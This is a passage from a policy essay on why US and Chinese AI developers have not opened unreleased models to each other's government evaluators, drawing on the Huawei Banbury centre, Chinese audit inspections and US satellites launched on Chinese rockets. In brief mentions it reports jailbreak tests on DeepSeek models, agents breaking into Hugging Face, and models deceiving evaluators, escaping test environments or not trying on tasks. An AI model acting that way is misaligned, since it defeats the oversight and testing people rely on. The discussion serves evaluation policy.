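In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because engineers could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running on British networks. A year later it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and security, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. By 2021 the board saw considerable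 progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

Huawei gained about a decade of sales to British operators, then lost the 5G market for reasons that had little to do with the Banbury centre. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G networks. In May the United States tightened sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for future equipment. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) states that the board had no input into the decisions.

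The centre continued after the ban. By 2021 it belonged to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei owned indirectly. The public record of the centre's work largely ends with that year's report. It has less to check as operators remove Huawei's 5G equipment, though Huawei products elsewhere in British networks would still need checking.

### Audit papers and the threat of delisting

A company that sells shares in the United States must have an auditor check its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors by reading their working papers. These papers may include contracts, bank records, customer details and notes of awkward conversations with managers.

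For more than a decade China did not allow full inspections of auditors on its territory, arguing that the auditors' papers could contain state secrets. A 2013 memorandum was meant to let American officials obtain papers for particular investigations, but Jones Day's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) describes years of further negotiation about inspections. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two.

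The threat was large. About 200 Chinese companies, worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion in total, would have lost their American listings, according to SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It set three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
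- Its inspectors see complete working papers and may keep what they need, though they may only view certain items, such as personal data.
- They may interview anyone involved in an audit.

The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) called this the most detailed agreement the board had ever reached with China. China's securities regulator said that the Americans would receive papers through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. The two accounts are compatible, but each government emphasised what its own public wanted to hear, much as the two presidents had done in 2015 when they described their promise on hacking.

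Two weeks before the signing, five large Chinese state companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading and the cost of staying. Whatever their motive, leaving would eventually put their audit papers out of the PCAOB's reach, which made it easier for China to open the rest.

The inspections took place in Hong Kong, so no American inspector had to enter the mainland. From September to November 2022, more than 30 PCAOB staff examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access and withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it. The following May it reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. In November 2023 it fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million over misconduct,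 including cheating on internal training tests.

No later finding of obstruction is publicly known, and the law that threatens delisting remains in force in 2026. Compliance has not ended political pressure to delist Chinese companies. In 2025 two senior Republicans in Congress asked the SEC to delist 25 of them over alleged links to China's military, an issue unrelated to their auditors.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

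In the late 1980s the United States began letting American companies launch satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheaper than Western ones. A satellite had to spend weeks at a Chinese launch site, where engineers could have studied or photographed it. In December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement to prevent this. A Chinese government statement of July 1999, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1999), called the agreement's requirements strict and "almost harsh".

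The Chinese side needed to know the satellite's size and weight and how to attach it to the rocket, but did not need to see inside it. American companies kept custody of the satellite and hired private guards, and US Defense Department monitors supervised security. By 1999 China had carried out more than 20 commercial launches, nearly all of American-made satellites.

A select committee of the US House of Representatives later examined the safeguards and thought them weak. According to its report, *Protecting Sensitive Information at PRC Launch Sites*, the Defense Department sent too few monitors, on temporary assignments and with uneven experience. The monitors had no intermediate sanctions for companies that broke the rules. Only one guard company had bid for the work in the years before the report, and both the monitors and the satellite makers sharply criticised its staff.

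The most serious disclosures came from meetings about why Chinese rockets had failed. In January 1995 a rocket carrying a satellite built by Hughes, an American company, exploded after launch, and Hughes helped to investigate. In February 1996 another rocket, carrying a satellite built by Loral, crashed near the launch site and killed people on the ground. Insurers insisted on an independent review, and the Chinese launch company asked Wah Lim, a Loral executive, to chair it. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, he recruited four senior engineers from Loral, two from Hughes, one from a German company and several retired experts. The reviewers sent their preliminary report to the Chinese side before the US government had approved it.

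American officials feared that advice on fixing a satellite launcher would also improve China's missiles, which use similar technology. The companies had commercial reasons to help. After the 1995 accident, a Hughes executive wrote that the company could not let it "damage our relationships in China", according to the Los Angeles Times article *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets*.

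China then had 28 successful launches in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The advice may have helped, but China's own engineers were also working on the problems. The House committee accepted that Hughes and Loral could not have known whether China would use the information for military purposes. The Chinese government denied having stolen American satellite technology.

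In 1998 Congress moved the licensing of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which applied stricter controls, and American satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets. Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $13 million in 2000 over a separate case. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

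### What the better arrangements had in common

| | Microsoft and China | Huawei and Britain | Chinese audit papers | Satellites in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner exposed | Windows source code | Source code and equipment | Auditors' full working papers | Sealed satellites, and later advice on rocket failures |
| To whom | CNITSEC and seven partners | Cleared engineers, who reported to British officials | The US audit regulator | Chinese launch staff and engineers |
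| Where | Online and in a Chinese-run laboratory, then in Microsoft's centre | Huawei's centre in Banbury | Hong Kong | Chinese launch sites, and review meetings |
| Who employed the examiners | Chinese state bodies and companies | Huawei | The PCAOB | China's space industry |
| What stopped copying | Read-only access, audits and a licence | Huawei's control of the building and staff | View-only rules for some data, and Chinese officials taking part | Guards and US monitors, but little control over conversations |
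| What the owner gained | Goodwill and some sales | About a decade of British sales | Continued US listings | Cheap launches |
| How it ended | No visits after 2019; China turned to domestic software | Britain banned new 5G equipment in 2020 | No known end | US licensing changes and fines |

The Banbury centre and the audit inspections worked best, if success means that the examiner learned what it needed and the owner kept the rest secret. Both produced damaging public findings, and there is no well-known case of a commercial secret leaking from either. The guards, despite their faults, also seem to have protected the satellites reasonably well, since the main scandal concerned advice that engineers gave the Chinese side.

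The owner's side had considerable control over how the examination took place. Huawei owned the building in Banbury, and the audit inspectors came to Hong Kong. Microsoft had less control at first, and the allegations in the 2009 cable concern the organisations that used its first laboratory. Its later centre had better safeguards, but by then the Chinese government was moving towards domestic software.

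The examining country could also penalize companies heavily without going to court. Britain could stop its operators from buying Huawei equipment, and the United States could end trading in Chinese shares. The audit case shows the effect most clearly. China had resisted full inspections for over a decade, but agreed to them within two years of the law that threatened delisting. These penalties give a company that wants access to a market a reason to open up, but they don't give the examiner a reason to keep what it learns secret.

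No foreign government was penalized for a leak in any of these cases. Microsoft could remove a security company from its warning programme, and the United States could fine its own satellite makers, but neither could do much to CNITSEC or to a Chinese rocket engineer who remembered the satellite makers' advice. The owners of the secrets therefore had to rely on limiting what the other side learned, as countries hosting treaty inspectors do.

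Companies also needed consent from their own governments. Chinese auditors could not lawfully hand over their papers until Chinese regulators agreed, and each American satellite needed an export licence. The satellite case went wrong when engineers shared information before their own government had approved it.

Doing well in an inspection did not protect companies from a change in politics. Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment after American sanctions, and American politicians have called for delisting Chinese companies even though those companies' auditors now accept inspection. Four cases are also a small sample, and probably one biased toward companies that agreed, since companies rarely announce that they considered opening their secrets to a rival government and refused.

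### Were these secrets worth less than a frontier model?

One objection is that old operating-system code and accountants' notes are worth much less to a rival than the most advanced AI models. A thief can use a stolen model at once, but would need years and many engineers to build a business on stolen Windows source code. Chinese users could already buy pirated copies of Windows for a few dollars, so China did not need the code to get the product.

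The extent of the examiners' access matters as well as the product's value. Under structured access, an evaluator never receives the weights, but Microsoft let its examiners read the Windows code, which CNNMoney (2003) called the company's "most precious asset". Yet the operating systems that China now promotes to replace Windows, such as Kylin, use Linux. If Chinese engineers learned anything commercially useful from the Windows code, it did not result in a copy.

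The more lasting fear was that examiners would find weaknesses they could exploit. American government offices also ran Windows, so a flaw found in Beijing could have exposed them too. Huawei took a similar risk in Britain, where a GCHQ official chaired the oversight board. GCHQ breaks into foreign networks as well as defending British ones, and Huawei sold much of the same equipment around the world. Both companies accepted this risk to keep selling.

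Audit papers have little value as technology, but China treated them as a matter of state. It risked the listings of companies worth at least $1 trillion before it opened the papers to inspectors. A secret's market value is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a government will defend it. The two sides made progress when they could handle the most sensitive material separately. Inspectors got view-only access to personal data, and large state companies had already decided to leave New York.

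The objection is most persuasive in the satellite case, which came closest to military power. The United States tolerated the risk while the satellite stayed sealed. But guards could not take back the engineers' explanation of why a rocket had failed, and the US government feared that it would make Chinese missiles more reliable. The government punished the companies and tightened the rules until the trade stopped. A report on how to bring out a model's hacking abilities would be more like the engineers' advice than an auditor's notes.

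The cases also did not involve a race like the current one in AI. The PCAOB does not compete with the companies whose accounts it checks, and Britain had no large manufacturer to rival Huawei. China wanted its own operating system, but Microsoft was so far ahead that a few hints would have changed little. A leading AI developer may be only months ahead of its closest rivals, so a hint that would have been harmless to Microsoft in 2003 could erase much of that lead.

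## Why has no developer opened an unreleased model to the other side's government?

Microsoft showed its source code to Chinese examiners, and Huawei showed its code to British examiners, because each wanted to keep selling in the examiners' country. As of December 2026, no US developer is publicly known to have offered an unreleased AI model to Chinese government evaluators, and no Chinese developer is known to have offered one to US evaluators. The evidence for this is limited, because a search of English-language news found no offers by Chinese developers but did not cover Chinese-language reports or offers by US developers. Companies also have little reason to announce an offer that failed.

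US developers open unreleased models to some governments, including a foreign one, but not to China's. Five of them have agreements with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names UK AISI among the testers who attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. There are several possible reasons why neither side's developers give the other's government this access. A reason that holds for one side often fails for the other, because the leading US developers keep their best models closed while many Chinese developers publish their weights.

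### A request in Singapore

The nearest known case is a request from the Chinese side. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and limited access to the US government and selected partners. That month a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff at a meeting in Singapore held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. The New York Times reported on 12 May that the representative wanted Anthropic to change its policy so that China could have the model, and that Anthropic refused. A summary of the story in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), says that the contact alarmed the White House's National Security Council and that some officials saw it as one of several ways Beijing was trying to get the most advanced American AI.

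The representative asked to use the model, and the newspaper's summary mentions no test plan, confidentiality terms or government institute to do the testing. Governments often use unofficial meetings of this kind to sound each other out, but this request did not come from a government, and Anthropic's partners already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer a Chinese institute that proposed two weeks of supervised testing, though a more favorable answer seems unlikely.

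Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half Chinese-owned. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and help intelligence services. The ban does not appear to have kept Chinese companies from using Anthropic's products, according to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, which carries a Bloomberg report in Spanish. These rules concern customers, and an evaluator is not quite a customer. But a company that won't sell a subscription to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore is unlikely to give a Chinese state institute access to a model without safeguards.

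### Eighteen days of export control

US law briefly forbade such access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). It made no exception for allies, so as written it barred UK AISI as well as Chinese institutes.

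CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported a partial easing of the restriction on 26 June. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement altogether in a letter of 30 June, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

Before June, export law was even less of an obstacle. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that no export restriction had applied to these models. A Biden administration rule would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Even that rule would not have settled whether structured access was allowed, because structured access never hands over the weights.

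The Commerce Department used its power to tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the power covered this use. Export law applies inside the United States when a company "releases" technology to a foreign national. In 2016 the department wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who sends a model questions sees its answers but never its weights or code. The government could reply that a user with enough answers can distil a copy of the model. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of software that computers run, even though an engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

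By the same reasoning, a Chinese evaluator who only sent questions through an interface probably would not be receiving an export. One who sat in the developer's office and read design documents probably would be, and the developer would then need a licence if any control on that technology covered China. The letter to Anthropic cited an existing rule on military-intelligence users in a group of countries that includes China, so an institute with military-intelligence ties could have been a problem at any time. US law therefore explains the lack of deep access better than the lack of any access.

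The dates also count against the order as an explanation. Anthropic turned down the think tank two months before the order, and no offer has come to light in the five months since it ended. But the order left a lasting warning to developers. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest product. An unnamed official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A developer considering a test in Beijing would now ask the US government first, and the government could refuse without a statute.

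Chinese law is similarly vague. Since 2020, China's list of restricted technology exports has included some kinds of AI, such as speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, which need an export licence. Companies also need a security review before they send "important data" abroad. Neither rule clearly covers a foreign evaluator who sends questions to a server in Hangzhou. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba already publish complete model weights that anyone can download, including the US government. If Chinese law allows that, it seems unlikely to forbid showing that government the same weights a month before release, though an official could decide that it does.

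### What the evaluator could do with the model

American complaints about China's AI industry mostly concern distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In that light, opening an unreleased model to the Chinese government sounds reckless.

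The risk of distillation is a weaker reason to refuse access than it looks, because an evaluation produces relatively few answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The two-week evaluation in the London example produced 10,000 answers, or one for every 1,600 exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. Each of an evaluator's answers may be more useful for distillation, because it can include the model's raw reasoning. But a developer could limit a small supervised test to a few thousand answers, and a company that wanted millions would keep using fraudulent accounts.

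Hacking ability is a much better reason to refuse. To find out whether a model can break into networks, the evaluator has to make it try. A Chinese state evaluator with a version of Mythos without safeguards could finish its exercises in the first week and spend the second searching for flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies run. The developer would see this in its logs and could close the accounts, but the evaluator would still know about any flaws it had found. Neither an NDA nor redaction would help, because the harm would come from the test itself rather than from a leak in the usual sense.

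The size of the American lead makes opening a model riskier for US developers, because a company that is further ahead has more to lose from a careless hint. 自由時報 reports that some US officials and people in the industry think the latest models widened the lead from about six months to between nine months and a year, though other officials warn that China has caught up quickly before.

All of this applies less to a Chinese developer that is about to publish its weights anyway. If it let CAISI in a month early, CAISI would see only what will soon be public. The developer might lose some surprise and a few weeks' head start, but it would have its safeguards tested by people who have seen most of the leading American models. If fear of leaks were the main obstacle, Chinese offers to the United States should be easier to find than American offers to China.

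Chinese developers may have a different secret to protect, which is that their models rely on abilities extracted from American ones. A November report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction, and it recommends penalizing those responsible. A Chinese developer that opened its offices to American government evaluators could be giving them evidence to use against it. Even a company that had done nothing wrong would face this risk, since it could hardly expect the benefit of the doubt.

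### Who in Beijing would do the testing?

A US developer that wanted to submit a model to the Chinese state would have trouble finding the right organization to receive it. The body that deals with foreign AI safety institutes is CnAISDA, which Chinese experts launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It did not appear to be set up to test advanced models.

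CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues believe them, but CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear. An American developer contracting with CnAISDA would therefore want to know which organisation had signed, who could see the results, and whether the signature bound any other member.

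Chinese institutes lack the authority to test models more than they lack the skill. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, has published its own tests of dangerous abilities in dozens of models. Singer and colleagues described the situation as of mid-2025, and an institute could have gained a testing role since then without much notice abroad.

Chinese regulators apply their power over models to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that such companies may have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Regulators can examine their training data and algorithms. No rule gives an outside evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory while it trains a model. An official committee's latest safety framework, which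 is only guidance, asks developers to check safety during training and lists models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments as risks.

Chinese regulators have no occasion to ask an American developer for anything if it has no public service in mainland China, and the leading US developers don't offer their chatbots there.

CAISI already tests American models before release, so the lack of a suitable body cannot explain why Chinese developers have not given the US government access to their unreleased models. CAISI's purpose is a more likely reason. The Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025 and told it to assess "adversary" AI systems alongside American ones. CAISI followed the instruction that September with an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.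 After that, a Chinese developer would not expect volunteering a model for testing to be good for business.

### Models that anyone can download

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without needing the company's cooperation, by downloading the published weights and running them on its own servers. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Other testers have examined Alibaba's Qwen models in much the same way. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests about biological weapons.

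Published weights give an evaluator better access in some ways than METR gets at Anthropic. The evaluator has white-box access and can run as many queries as it can pay for. Its private test questions stay on its own machines, and the developer can't send it a more cautious version of the model than the public gets.

But testing published weights comes too late, because if CAISI finds that a model helps people make weapons, nobody can withdraw the file. Evaluators also can't use downloaded weights to study models that a company uses only internally, and American evaluators have recently found much of what worries them in such models. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That is a reason for closer access than a download gives, although the committee's report is not a friendly request for it.

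The Chinese government, by contrast, cannot download Claude. A lack of need can explain why Americans haven't asked to see unreleased Chinese models, but by the same reasoning we would expect Chinese requests to see American ones. The approach in Singapore fits that expectation well.

Alibaba has already kept some of its largest Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. If Beijing required the same of China's strongest models, CAISI could test them only as a customer, through an interface that the developer controls, and its private hacking exercises would pass through Chinese computers. American evaluators would then have a strong reason, for the first time, to ask for something that only the developer could give.

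The Chinese developer would also have more to lose from a leak, since it would no longer be about to publish the same file. This could make a bargain easier, because each government would want to examine something the other side keeps secret, and each would have something similar at risk. Reciprocity protected secrets in chemical inspections under the same condition.

However, the circumstances might be bad for bargaining. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could turn Beijing against open releases. On Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she cites China's handling of COVID-19 to argue that the government would then close off access and not share what had happened. If she is right, American evaluators would lose the open models when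 they most wanted to know what had gone wrong with one of them.

### Trouble at home

A developer also has to consider its own government's reaction. In the United States, a conversation worried the National Security Council even though Anthropic had said no. Semafor reported that the White House imposed the June order partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, and the basis for the suspicion is unclear. According to Nolan, Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave another reason for the order, saying that Anthropic had refused to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Still, if rumours of unauthorised Chinese access may have helped to take a product off the world market for two weeks, a developer could reasonably conclude that an authorised visit by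 Chinese officials would be hard to defend.

Congress would be no more forgiving. The foreword to the November report compares Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies bought and later had to remove at public expense. The report also criticises American companies that help supply training data for Chinese models. Congress could easily attack an American company that helped a Chinese institute, whatever the terms of the test.

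Chinese companies face comparable pressure. 自由時報 reported that in 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, and told AI start-ups not to accept American investment without official approval. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Founders under this pressure are not free to give an American agency an unreleased model.

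No developer is known to have given the other side's evaluators access, so there is no known case of either government punishing one for it. The evidence comes from how both governments reacted to smaller things. Fear of punishment is still consistent with the lack of access on both sides and throughout the period, including the months when no export control applied.

### China's objections

Chinese officials and state media describe the American restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. In August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set out conditions for talks on AI. It said that the United States must first prove that its companies follow the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, and that the two sides must work together to distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition (Deccan Chronicle, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms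 for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026). The following month China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries use national security as a cover for denying others advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report.

Some of these complaints are self-serving, but two are fair. The first is about defence against hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies so that they could find and repair holes in their software before criminals found them. Chinese banks and hospitals run much of the same software but did not get that chance. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private worry in China about a powerful model it has no way to examine. According to Perfil, Chinese officials fear that someone could use such a model against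 them, and they ask why Anthropic refuses even ordinary use. American officials would ask the same question about a closed Chinese model with the same abilities.

The other reason is the demand for equal audits. American developers choose which evaluators to admit and on what terms, and Dario Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators is still voluntary. Chinese regulators, by contrast, can demand to see how a company trained the model behind a public service. It is awkward for Washington to insist that China's models are unsafe when American law does not require a developer to let anyone inspect its models.

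The complaints would be more persuasive if China had offered anything in return. Yuyuantantian asked for proof of American audits without proposing that CAISI visit a Chinese laboratory. The think tank in Singapore asked for access to the model. A proposal for a joint test would have been much harder to dismiss as an attempt to obtain American technology.

Each side is partly right about distillation. Schaefer reports a new Chinese argument that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice. Learning from a competitor's product is normal, and American AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. But using thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade a seller's terms is different, and it makes the American refusal to share easier to understand.

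### Would better courts have closed the gap?

The difficulty of enforcing promises across the Pacific would affect both sides equally, but the earlier cases show that it can't be the whole reason. Microsoft and Chinese auditors both disclosed secrets to the other side's government, even though Microsoft had no realistic way to sue a Chinese state body over what its examiners remembered, and the auditors had little hope of successfully suing an American regulator.

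A simple condition separates the part that courts play from the rest. A developer gains by lending its model if

B > p(L − R) + H

where

- B is what the developer expects to get for the access;
- p is the chance that the evaluator leaks or misuses what it learns;
- L is what that would cost the developer;
- R is what the developer could recover through a court;
- H is the cost of its own government's displeasure.

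For illustration, if L is 100, p is 0.1 and H is zero, the expected loss is 10 without a court and 0.1 × 80 = 8 with a court that would return 20. The lack of a court may also make the evaluator bolder, and if p doubles to 0.2, the expected loss rises to 20. A company that expected to earn 50 from the other country would go ahead in all three cases, and one that expected to earn 2 would refuse in all three. Having a court changes the decision only when B is between 8 and 20.

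Microsoft's B included the whole Chinese market for Windows, and the Chinese audit firms' B included keeping their clients' American listings. For AI developers, B is close to zero in both directions. American companies don't sell their chatbots in mainland China and have mostly stopped trying. When Apple needed an AI model for its iPhones there, it chose Alibaba's. Chinese developers already reach American customers without anyone's permission, because the customers download the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee found that users across the American economy choose these models for their low price and because they perform nearly as well as the best.

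| Possible reason | If it were enough, US developers would | If it were enough, Chinese developers would | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law forbids it | have been free to offer access before 12 June and after 30 June 2026 | be free to offer it, since they publish weights | Poorly, except for employee-like access |
| A leak or misuse costs too much | refuse access to their strongest models | have little to lose if they publish soon afterwards | Well for the US, partly for China |
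| Nobody could enforce a promise | refuse | refuse | Both refuse, but other companies took the same risk |
| The other side has no evaluator with a mandate | find nobody to approach | be able to approach CAISI | Well for the US only |
| There is no need | receive Chinese requests | receive no American requests | Well for China; the Singapore request fits too |
| The home government would punish it | refuse without official approval | refuse without official approval | Well for both, though no one has tested it |

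The home government's likely reaction is the only reason that could explain on its own why developers in both countries have held back, but it has the least direct evidence. Each of the other reasons matters on only one side. If Washington approved, an American developer would still worry about what a Chinese evaluator might do with a model that can break into networks, and would still have nobody obvious to send it to. If Beijing approved, a Chinese developer would have less to fear from a leak, but it would be submitting its model to an agency that has so far used its tests to warn people off Chinese models.

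The size of B is the part that governments could change most quickly. A US law could allow federal contractors to use a Chinese model only if CAISI had tested it before release, much as the delisting law required audit inspections for a New York listing. That would give Chinese developers their first reason to submit a model for testing. It would work less well than the audit law did, since American companies outside the rule could still download the weights. Beijing would also have to agree, as it did for the auditors. China could offer American developers registration for public services in return for a test, but after June 2026 probably none would dare to apply.

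## What could stand in for the missing trust?

Market access would give developers a reason to open their models, but it would not stop the other side's evaluators from misusing what they learned. An evaluator keeps a secret if its gain from leaking is no larger than the chance of being caught multiplied by what it would then lose. Anything that stands in for trust therefore has to make a leak less valuable, easier to detect or more damaging to the leaker.

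### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a dialogue on AI, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade talks. Officials from both countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but announced no agreement.

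After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments published almost identical commitments, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both said they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits again in November and set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions testing.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is a hope about future talks, and it concerns how to test models, not access to them.

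The incident channel could make leaks easier to detect, depending on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model would count and who would staff each end. If so, a developer's government could raise a suspected theft within hours, but it would be asking for help from the government it suspected. The channel suits accidents better. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the first government would urgently need to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

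Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

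Bessent described a more specific result, that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

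United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. No public report confirms that it happened or describes its results. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His proposal would go further than Bessent's exchange of practices because it concerns obligations.

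Placing the dialogue inside trade talks gives each government a way to punish the other for cheating, since tariffs and chip sales are already under negotiation. But a quarrel over trade can end the dialogue. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A government that expects the talks to collapse anyway has less to lose by cheating.

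### Why methods are easier to share than models

Two evaluators can compare methods without seeing each other's models. They might discuss how often to repeat an exercise, how to keep questions out of training data, or how to tell whether a model has failed a task or stopped trying.

Suppose American evaluators find that models solve twice as many hacking exercises when they can run their own programs and try again after a mistake. They tell their Chinese counterparts, who pass the advice to Alibaba without permission. Alibaba then gets a more accurate picture of how dangerous its next model is, which the Americans wanted anyway. This leak harms nobody, so the arrangement needs no court and no way of tracing leaks. Some of this exchange already happens in public. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and any Chinese laboratory can download it.

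Some methods are more sensitive. Instructions for bringing out a model's hacking ability also help someone who wants to use that ability. A large set of exercises that a computer can mark automatically is valuable training material, because reinforcement learning needs scored attempts. Governments can avoid most of this risk by sharing how they write and run tests while keeping the exercises private.

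The more likely failure is that each delegation presents only what it has already published. Even in a frank exchange, Washington would learn how China tests its models but not what the tests found.

### Running the other side's tests at home

The two sides could learn how each other's models score by swapping tests. CAISI would send a set of tests to a Chinese developer, which would run them on its own unreleased model and report the score. A Chinese institute would do the same with an American developer. The evaluator would have no access to the model, so it could leak only the score.

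The developer now has the temptation to cheat, because it can report a false score. To deter this, the evaluator needs a good chance of detecting a false score, which published weights make possible. Before release, the developer would hand over its score and a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code. After release, CAISI would download the model, check the fingerprint and repeat the test.

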